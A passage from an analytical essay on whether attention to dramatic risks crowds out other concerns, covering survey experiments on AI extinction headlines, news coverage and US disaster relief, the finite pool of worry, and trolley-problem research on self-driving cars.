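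Both replications asked people what they would give, whereas Small and colleagues had people donate real money. That difference probably doesn't explain the failures, because a review led by René Bekkers of VU Amsterdam found that the effect also failed in field experiments (Lake, 2026, *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*). Identified victims may still change how people feel. In the five experiments of *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, they produced stronger feelings but not larger donations. *The elusive power of the individual victim* is more relevant to regulation because it measured support for policies as well as donations. It found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

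The effect is still widely seen as well established, although the evidence for it has weakened. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a paper on whether language models show the same bias, calls it one of the most robust findings in moral psychology. Critics of AI safety agendas would do better not to rely on the effect.

A related fundraising technique, *unit asking*, has done better. A charity first asks donors what they would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. The experiments on victim identifiability strongly supported it, and Lake includes it among the methods that survived replication. In this technique, thinking about one child increases giving to the group rather than crowding it out.

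### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. In each experiment, three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

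Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, in May, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions, one about *likelihood* within the next ten years and one about *impact* if the outcome occurred. In Study 3, in June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

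The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the estimate if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to look significant by chance, so they also calculated P-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
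|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
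| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks were also above zero, whereas they should have been negative if the headlines had drawn concern away from present harms. Only one of these six is statistically significant after adjustment, the rise of 0.18 in Study 1, and it comes from the capability question that Hoes and Gilardi had begun to distrust. This is weak evidence that alarm about extinction may also raise concern about everyday harms.

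The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Bias or job losses may well seem less serious when compared with human extinction. The result should not be ignored just because its adjusted P-value of 0.051 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A better reason to doubt the drop is that Study 3 did not find it. With more participants, the estimate was +0.11, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. That interval includes a small drop but not one of 0.42. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. The drop could conceivably depend on one of these differences, though chance is the simpler explanation.

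### What the ratings measure

In every group, people rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. The three main questions don't quite measure worry, though, because someone can think extinction is unlikely in the next ten years and still worry about it.

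Surprisingly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks. They probably gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious, and a scale that stops at ten left little room to rate a catastrophe for humanity above biased software or lost jobs. If so, the impact ratings are a crude way to detect distraction or rule it out.

The treatment may also have been weak. By February 2024, the public had already heard a year of extinction warnings. The control group saw no headlines in the experiment, but many of its members had surely seen some before. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines, not how people would think about AI if the 2023 warnings had never happened. The headlines also raised ratings of existential risk only modestly, so there was little new concern to displace other concerns.

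Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading, so the ratings can't show whether an effect fades after a day or builds up over months of coverage. Researchers who follow the same people for years can look for a "finite pool of worry", in which more concern about one problem leaves less for another.

Participants also didn't have to choose between risks in the main questions. They could give ten points each to extinction, bias and job losses, whereas a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to each. A closer test of the critics' claim would have some participants read about extinction, then ask everyone to divide a fixed sum between research on catastrophe and research on present harms. Even then, the public might not behave like legislators or programme officers, who answer to voters, boards and lobbyists.

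In the University of Zurich release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The paper's title omits this qualification and claims more than the experiments can support.

### Later studies and a change of mind

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both can be true, since a minister can drop a bill on biased software while voters worry about bias as much as before.

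Other recent studies have tested how people react to arguments about catastrophe, which is only half of the distraction hypothesis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention existential risk. Repeating this experiment with questions about present harms would be useful, because experts are closer than the general public to the people who set research agendas. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 about how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved. The audience had chosen to hear about the subject, and a change in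 their answers would not show whether their concern about other issues had changed.

Some people who worry mainly about extinction raised a different objection, that the Zurich paper tested whether talk of catastrophe lowers concern about present harms but not whether talk of present harms lowers concern about catastrophe. They suspect that it might, because someone who thinks bias is the real problem may put money and talent into fixing bias and neglect the larger danger. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis did run in only one direction, but their design and public data could be used to test the other, because one group read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks.

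Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, publicly praised the paper. He said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, but that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy.

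Narayanan thought that events had not supported the second kind either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he had seen many cases in which the AI safety and AI ethics camps benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he had previously believed the opposite, but it is one observer's interpretation. Two coalitions can both gain from the same executive order and still compete for a legislator's time the following year.

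## What news and policy records show about competition for attention

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did little to lower survey respondents' concern about AI's present harms. Governments may behave differently, because officials respond to the news as well as to voters' beliefs. The best evidence on this comes from American relief for foreign disasters, which competed for news coverage with sport, murder trials and wars.

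*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) opens with two storms in India. One, in May 1999, killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims got no US relief. The other storm, of similar size, had struck about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for aid.

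Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to 19% of them, and the evening news on the main American networks covered around 10%.

### The Olympics as a natural experiment

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief than those that didn't. This doesn't show that coverage led to relief, because a severe earthquake attracts both reporters and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may alert the press. Adjusting for the numbers killed and affected reduces the gap to between 13 and 16 points, and unrecorded differences in severity may explain part of the remaining gap.

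Eisensee and Strömberg avoided this problem by using two *instrumental variables*, which change the supposed cause (here, coverage) but have no other connection with the outcome (relief). One was the Olympic Games, which accounted for an average of 3.6 network news stories a day while they lasted and whose dates are unrelated to how badly disaster victims need help. The other was *news pressure*, the number of minutes a day's broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those items took sixteen and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

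The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how much the instrument lowers coverage. When the top three items took 2.4 minutes longer, the chance that a disaster made the news fell by about 4 percentage points.
2. Measure how much the same instrument lowers relief. The chance of relief fell by about 3 points.
3. Divide the change in relief by the change in coverage. If busy news periods affect relief only by keeping disasters off the air, coverage raises the chance of relief by 3 ÷ 4, or about 75 points.

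The full version combines both instruments and adjusts for country, year, month, type of disaster and severity. It gives an effect of 68 points, with a standard error of 25, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 18. This estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a slow news day and drop on a busy one. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 was certain to get American relief, and many small disasters were certain to get none. For all disasters together, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

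Even so, a disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

The study's design would fail if big events distracted officials regardless of television coverage. To check, Eisensee and Strömberg left out four summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the link between the Olympics and relief stayed as strong. They also left out the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure, reasoning that a slow month for television news was unlikely to make ambassadors more generous. The estimated effect of news on relief was about the same, though the estimate was much less precise.

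This is crowding out in the strict sense, because relief at quieter times provides the estimate of *s*₀ that arguments about AI usually lack. But the Olympics are unrelated to disasters, whereas extinction and biased software are both stories about AI, and coverage of one story may increase coverage of a related one. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, within the previous three days. Eisensee and Strömberg caution that the public may already have been interested in disasters at those times. Still, much of the dispute over AI depends on whether stories about extinction reduce coverage of biased software, as the Olympics do with floods, or increase it, as coverage of one earthquake may do for the next.

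### Volcanoes, famines and floods

Television networks also favour some kinds of disaster over others. They covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg say in their introduction that 40,000 people must die in a drought for the same chance of coverage as one death in a volcanic disaster. In their detailed results, however, that figure (38,920 before rounding) is for food shortages, and the figure for droughts is 2,395.

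The ratios are so large because coverage responds weakly to the number of deaths. A volcanic disaster starts 64 points ahead of a food shortage with the same toll, and each tenfold rise in deaths adds only about 14 points. A food shortage therefore needs about 10^4.6, or roughly 40,000, times as many deaths to close the gap. The bias is real, but this famous figure is very rough because small errors in the estimates change it greatly. The records include only 38 food shortages, and moving the estimate for them by one standard error in either direction changes the ratio to about 7,500 or 200,000.

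The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance helped in 30% of droughts and 27% of volcanic disasters, although droughts seldom made the news. Droughts killed far more people on average, and officials evidently had other ways to learn about them. News coverage may have shifted some aid towards photogenic disasters without determining where most of it went.

The preference for dramatic events extends beyond American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to compare how often foreign media mentioned a country before and after a disaster there. Coverage of the country rose by 7.4% in the three days after an earthquake, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm, but it didn't rise systematically after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

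*Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version of the study in August 2026. The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) reports more than 2,600 disasters since 2016, while the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) reports 3,769, the same as the 2025 preprint, but both describe the same pattern. Coverage also rises steeply once a disaster has killed about 20 people, and it depends on where the deaths occur. By the model's estimate, German media would give a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that killed 62 in Mexico or 43 in Italy.

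The method can miss coverage of droughts because they have no obvious first day. Even if reporters wrote about a drought for months, a jump in coverage within three days of its official start would be unlikely. Floods usually have a clear start, so the method is a less likely explanation for their absence from foreign news. The study supports the AI argument's premise that editors prefer sudden, visible harm, but it doesn't show that earthquake stories displaced flood stories.

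### Attention runs out faster than worry

The psychologist Elke Weber originally proposed the idea of a finite pool of worry, in which one fear displaces another, to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Researchers were able to test this idea on climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. Three of the four ratings of climate change's seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

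But people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

A larger study by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found the same difference. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) combined surveys with news and Twitter data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that people whose worry about COVID-19 increased also tended to become more worried about climate change. It also found that when COVID-19 took up more of the news, terrorism got less coverage, but unemployment and the economy got more. Unemployment was a consequence of the pandemic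 and terrorism was not, which again suggests that a big story crowds out unrelated subjects and can draw attention to related ones.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) lists several studies that suggest worry is limited. Recessions seem to have lowered concern about climate change in Britain and America, and Norwegians became slightly less concerned about it during the pandemic. In one survey experiment, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about climate change. The experiment is especially relevant because it measured support for policy, which is closer to what critics of AI agendas care about than ratings of worry are.

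In Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own data, however, the Ukrainians most affected by the war worried more about extreme weather than those least affected. In autumn 2023 a polling institute telephoned 2,014 Ukrainians and asked how far the war had changed their lives. Among those who answered ten out of ten, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of high concern were 2.35 times as great in the worst-affected group. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war changed how much anyone worried. Anxious people may give high answers to both questions, and people whose homes have been damaged have good reason to fear storms. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites other work in which worry about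 the climate fell during armed conflicts.

Airtime limits how much attention the news can give, but worry has no comparable limit. If a half-hour broadcast spends 16 minutes on a verdict, everything else has to fit into the remaining 14. Only an exceptional event can lift that limit. Eisensee and Strömberg had to leave out 11 September 2001 because the networks abandoned the half-hour format. A person who has begun to fear a virus, however, does not have to fear rising seas less.

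Attention and concern may still be connected over time. Psychologists found that "simply directing your attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily" made it seem more frightening, according to CU Boulder (2020), and they warned that a risk seems less dangerous when people stop thinking about it. Concern about climate change may have held up in 2020 because the issue was already familiar. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Most people know far less about biased lending software, and their concern about it might fade after a year out of the news.

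### Records from the AI alarm of 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who felt closer to the AI safety camp than to its critics searched that year's records for signs that concern about extinction was distracting from present harms. One test used Google searches since January 2022 and relied on the assumption that general interest in AI is the only thing that drives searches for both topics.

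On that assumption, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowered searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.44. It raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, by 0.3. The estimate for algorithmic bias was +0.2, but the interval included zero, as did the intervals for most other topics and people.

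The researcher admitted that the assumption is weak. A copyright lawsuit that made headlines in a month when extinction had dropped out of the news would produce a negative estimate even if neither subject affected the other. Searches about copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the alarm than in the months before it, though if the model is right, they would have risen further without the alarm.

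Other records from 2023 showed little sign of displacement. Prominent critics of the AI industry gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring's warnings as before them. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

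Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so money paid in August may reflect decisions from before the alarm. The alarm may also have helped funding by persuading donors that AI mattered or that somebody should fund the other side. These records are not enough to separate such effects from the general boom in AI that followed ChatGPT.

The policy record is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. But at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with everyday harms. Like a half-hour broadcast, a summit agenda has limited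 room, so adding one subject can leave out another. Without the alarm about existential risk, though, the summit might have held three roundtables on fairness, or it might not have happened.

### News and opinion since then

News reports of AI harms seem to have focused mainly on risks other than extinction. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India. They used GPT-4o to identify reports of harmful effects and sort them by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often, although right-leaning American outlets reported misuse by malicious people most often. The sample leaves out most paywalled articles, and it can't show what editors would have published if nobody had warned of extinction.

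By autumn 2026, fear of extinction from AI was widespread, but so were other fears about the technology. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about limiting environmental harm.

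These polls are consistent with Mollick's complaint about lost attention, because people who want their government to protect workers may still read very little about workers. Mollick also told Mills that the views of workers and managers rarely appear in reporting on AI.

Changes in opinion over time offer a better test than any single poll. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If fear of extinction makes people less concerned about other harms, liberals' worry about jobs and bias should have fallen relative to conservatives' over those three years. Testing this directly would require the same questions about jobs and bias in both years. The nearest available figures cover the risks of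 AI as a whole. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

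## Self-driving cars: surveys of crash dilemmas and their influence

Critics of AI agendas say that vivid cases take up researchers' and lawmakers' time. Self-driving cars are a good test of this claim. In 2016, Crawford and Calo complained that focusing on a driverless car facing a trolley problem framed AI's social effects too narrowly. Since then, psychologists have put such dilemmas to millions of people, transport researchers have counted the papers that mention them, and Germany has passed a law that covers them.

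### From trolleys to cars

The runaway trolley comes from an essay on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver must choose whether to steer it away from five people and towards one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can prevent deadly riots by having an innocent person executed. Each would sacrifice one person for several, yet steering seems acceptable and the execution doesn't. Foot argued that this is because the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody either way and may choose the smaller number, whereas the judge would harm one person to help others.

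Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. By Foot's reasoning, the bystander should not pull the switch, because that would be doing harm in order to help. Thomson thought that pulling it was permissible, but that pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley was not. Strictly speaking, the *trolley problem* is the puzzle of why these two cases differ. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) cites a study in which about 90% of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10% accepted the push. Philosophers never agreed on an explanation, and Thomson eventually abandoned her view that the bystander may pull the switch.

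Writers adapted the trolley problem to self-driving cars by replacing the trolley with a car and the bystander with the car's software. In one version, retold in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016), a child runs into the road just before a tunnel. The car cannot brake in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. A human driver would react by reflex, but programmers decide the car's response long before the crash. The philosopher Patrick Lin argues that the programmers therefore bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than the driver would.

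Foot and Thomson compared cases to find the principle behind people's judgements, but with self-driving cars the usual question is just what the car should do.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put that question to the public through a website they launched in June 2016. Visitors saw two pictures of a car whose brakes had failed and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible combinations.

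The site varied nine factors. Visitors chose between people and pets, more lives and fewer, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit people, people of high and low social status, pedestrians who crossed legally and jaywalkers, pedestrians and passengers, and staying on course and swerving. Because the site mixed these factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate each one's effect averaged over the others.

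"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions on crash dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

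The design leaves out much of what makes real crashes difficult. Every character's age and fate was certain. Awad and colleagues call this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Their visitors also chose to take part, so the sample does not represent any country's population.

Visitors also had no option to say that the car should treat both sides equally. Hölzer discusses a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that included this option. The share who wanted to save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. A slim majority, 53.1%, still preferred to spare people who obeyed the traffic rules.

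The same study may even undermine the preference for saving more lives. A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6% still wanted the car to save as many people as possible, and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks the book swapped the two figures. If he is right, the best-known finding of dilemma surveys depends heavily on which answers people can choose. But equal treatment gives little guidance on where a car without brakes should go.

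### The dilemma in research and industry

Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, compared what academics and companies write about the ethics of self-driving cars. They searched two databases and kept 238 academic papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant items. More than half of these mentioned the trolley problem. They then looked for reports by the 66 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California, and found 86 usable documents from 29 of them.

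None of the 86 documents described a trolley case. Companies wrote instead about rare "edge cases", the simulations they use to prepare for them, and slowing down where a parked car might hide a child. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no passengers, came closest to describing a dilemma. It said its vehicle could put people's safety ahead of its cargo in an unavoidable collision.

The contrast is striking, but both sides of the comparison are rough. The count of mentions includes papers that attack the trolley problem as well as papers that rely on it. The company reports were written for investors, customers and regulators, and manufacturers have little reason to tell those readers whom a car would hit in a crash dilemma. The count also stops in 2020. A 2023 review that Hölzer cites did not update it, but found that most publications on applying ethical theories to these cars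 still did not cover technical implementation.

Martinho and colleagues also checked the documents for 21 ethical issues and found that no company addressed fairness or discrimination. They suggest this is because companies prefer problems with engineering solutions. That is a more likely reason than the trolley problem, which can hardly have displaced fairness in documents that don't discuss trolley cases.

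Displacement of other topics is more plausible in universities. Himmelreich, a philosopher who has urged colleagues to spend less time on the trolley problem, said in Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* that philosophers had often followed "the agenda set by public discussion". If so, topics displaced in the news could also be displaced in research.

But it is unclear what these philosophers would otherwise have studied. Before self-driving cars, transport ethics dealt with subjects such as cost–benefit analysis and fair pricing, and attracted much less attention. Trolley problems may even have led some researchers to study transport's systemic harms. Goodall, a transport researcher, used trolley-style examples in 2014 and in 2016 was writing about how cars spread risk among road users. This is only one career, but if trolley problems simply drew researchers away from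 systemic harms, we would expect the opposite shift.

Awad originally presented the survey project as purely a description of public opinion, but he and two other team members later helped propose a "voting-based system for ethical decision making", which would combine people's answers to automate a car's choices. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes how other researchers then treated the data as a *benchmark*, a standard test for scoring their algorithms. LaCroix objects that a high score measures agreement with the average respondent, not whether the algorithm acts well. For example, an algorithm that matched the answers perfectly would favour executives over homeless people.

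### Would a car ever face one?

The most common objection to trolley cases is that they rarely happen. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, quotes an engineer who said that meeting one would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this objection the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and rejects it. Awad and colleagues think society must agree on an answer in advance, however rare the cases are.

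Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* gives the defenders' argument that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, a dilemma that arises once in 12 billion miles will arise 1,000 times a year. That is a good reason to have some answer ready. But at the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which Lundgren quotes, the same driving would kill about 131,000 people. On these figures, even a perfect rule for dilemmas would save far fewer lives than a 5% cut in ordinary fatal crashes.

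Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases may be inconsistent, because the collision must be unavoidable while the car still has enough control to determine whom it hits. The software has that control only if the steering and brakes work, in which case the car can usually brake. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues from the physics of tyres that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how poorly the car can predict the outcome.

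Defenders can still cite less extreme cases, which do occur. Martinho and colleagues retell one of Goodall's, in which an oncoming bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Nobody is certain to die, but the choice affects how much risk each person faces.

### Certain outcomes and uncertain roads

A real car works with probabilities. In Goodall's example, the car calculates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that the pedestrian will step into the road, and a 98% chance that the next lane is clear. Lundgren doubts that judgements about cases where deaths are certain apply to such situations. Exposing someone to a risk may be wrong even if no harm follows, and experiments have long shown that people's choices under risk do not simply follow from their choices between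 outcomes that are certain.

Keeling replies that the two kinds of decision are similar enough for trolley cases to be instructive. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that philosophers can put uncertainty into the thought experiment, for example with a switch that has an 80% chance of working. These replies are a good defense of philosophers' use of trolley cases, but a weaker defense of the Moral Machine, whose visitors answered 40 million questions that involved no uncertainty.

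Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains how far the trolley case is from the mathematics a car is likely to use, a *partially observed Markov decision process*. The car cannot observe the true state of the road, so it assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state s and updates these as sensor readings arrive. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the expected immediate reward for that action is

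Σ b(s) × R(s, a)

summed over all the states. The car adds the rewards it expects later, counted at a discount, and picks the action with the highest total. Then it repeats the whole calculation as the road changes. It therefore makes a long series of small choices instead of one large one, and the moral decisions lie mostly in the rewards its engineers set.

Roff thinks the trolley problem distracts people from those rewards. Lin thinks it draws attention to questions that engineers must answer anyway, such as whether the number of victims should matter. Goodall shows how useful this can be with a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that always minimises expected harm will hit the one with the helmet, so riders who take precautions become targets. The example exposes a flaw in a rule that sounds sensible, even if the situation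 never arises.

### Two programmers and a training set

Basl and Behrends come closest to describing crowding out in the training of a car's software. Much of the software in self-driving cars learns from examples, so somebody must choose the training examples. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes so that the car will do the right thing in them. The other warns that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and perhaps lead to more crashes.

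If the second programmer is right, leaving the dilemmas out of the car's training would save the most lives, though the car might then, on some rare occasion, steer into five people instead of one. The programmers would still have applied the trolley problem's lesson, that more lives count for more, but to all of the car's driving instead of one scene. Basl and Behrends offer no measurements, and whether training on rare crashes makes cars less safe overall is an engineering question. Martinho and colleagues' documents contain no sign that companies were making this trade-off.

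Lundgren makes a similar argument about public policy. Rules for how a car should crash apply only to the minority of crashes in which the car has a real choice, so he expects better safety requirements to save many more people. Society must first decide what "safe" means and how safe these cars should be before they go on the road, because cars that fail that standard won't need crash rules. Roundabouts, for instance, have more collisions than ordinary crossroads but fewer serious ones, so the choice of junction depends on whether the policy is to minimise crashes or deaths.

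Lundgren wrote before there was much evidence on how often self-driving cars crash, but his order of priorities is still convincing because a safety threshold affects every journey. That doesn't mean philosophers who write about trolley problems would be good at setting the threshold.

### Risk in ordinary traffic

Three of the Moral Machine's creators, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, have proposed a reading of the trolley problem that answers several of these objections. A car that gives a lorry slightly more room and a cyclist slightly less will almost never hit either on a given day. Over millions of journeys, though, some collisions are bound to happen, and the car's positioning affects who is in them. They call these cases *statistical trolleys*, and on their reading the choice arises whenever a car picks a position in its lane.

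Goodall found real examples in patents. One describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, this would transfer some risk from truck drivers to people in small cars without anyone's consent. A car that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles may also hit small, cheap ones more often, and their owners are more likely to be poor. This is a distributional harm, and it raises the same question as the trolley case about whose safety should take priority.

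In a Google patent, numerical weights determine how a self-driving car trades one risk against another. In the patent's example, a truck blocks the car's view of a traffic light, and the car must decide whether to change lanes to see it. Each bad event has a weight, which is multiplied by the event's probability to give a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. A collision with a car coming from behind has a weight of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so its penalty is 3. These numbers are only illustrations, but adjusting the weights changes who bears the risk.

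In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked members of the German public to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways through 99 positions. The chance of a collision was always small, but it was lowest in the middle and rose steeply toward either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one of the other road users was a cyclist, and whether participants were asked to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car.

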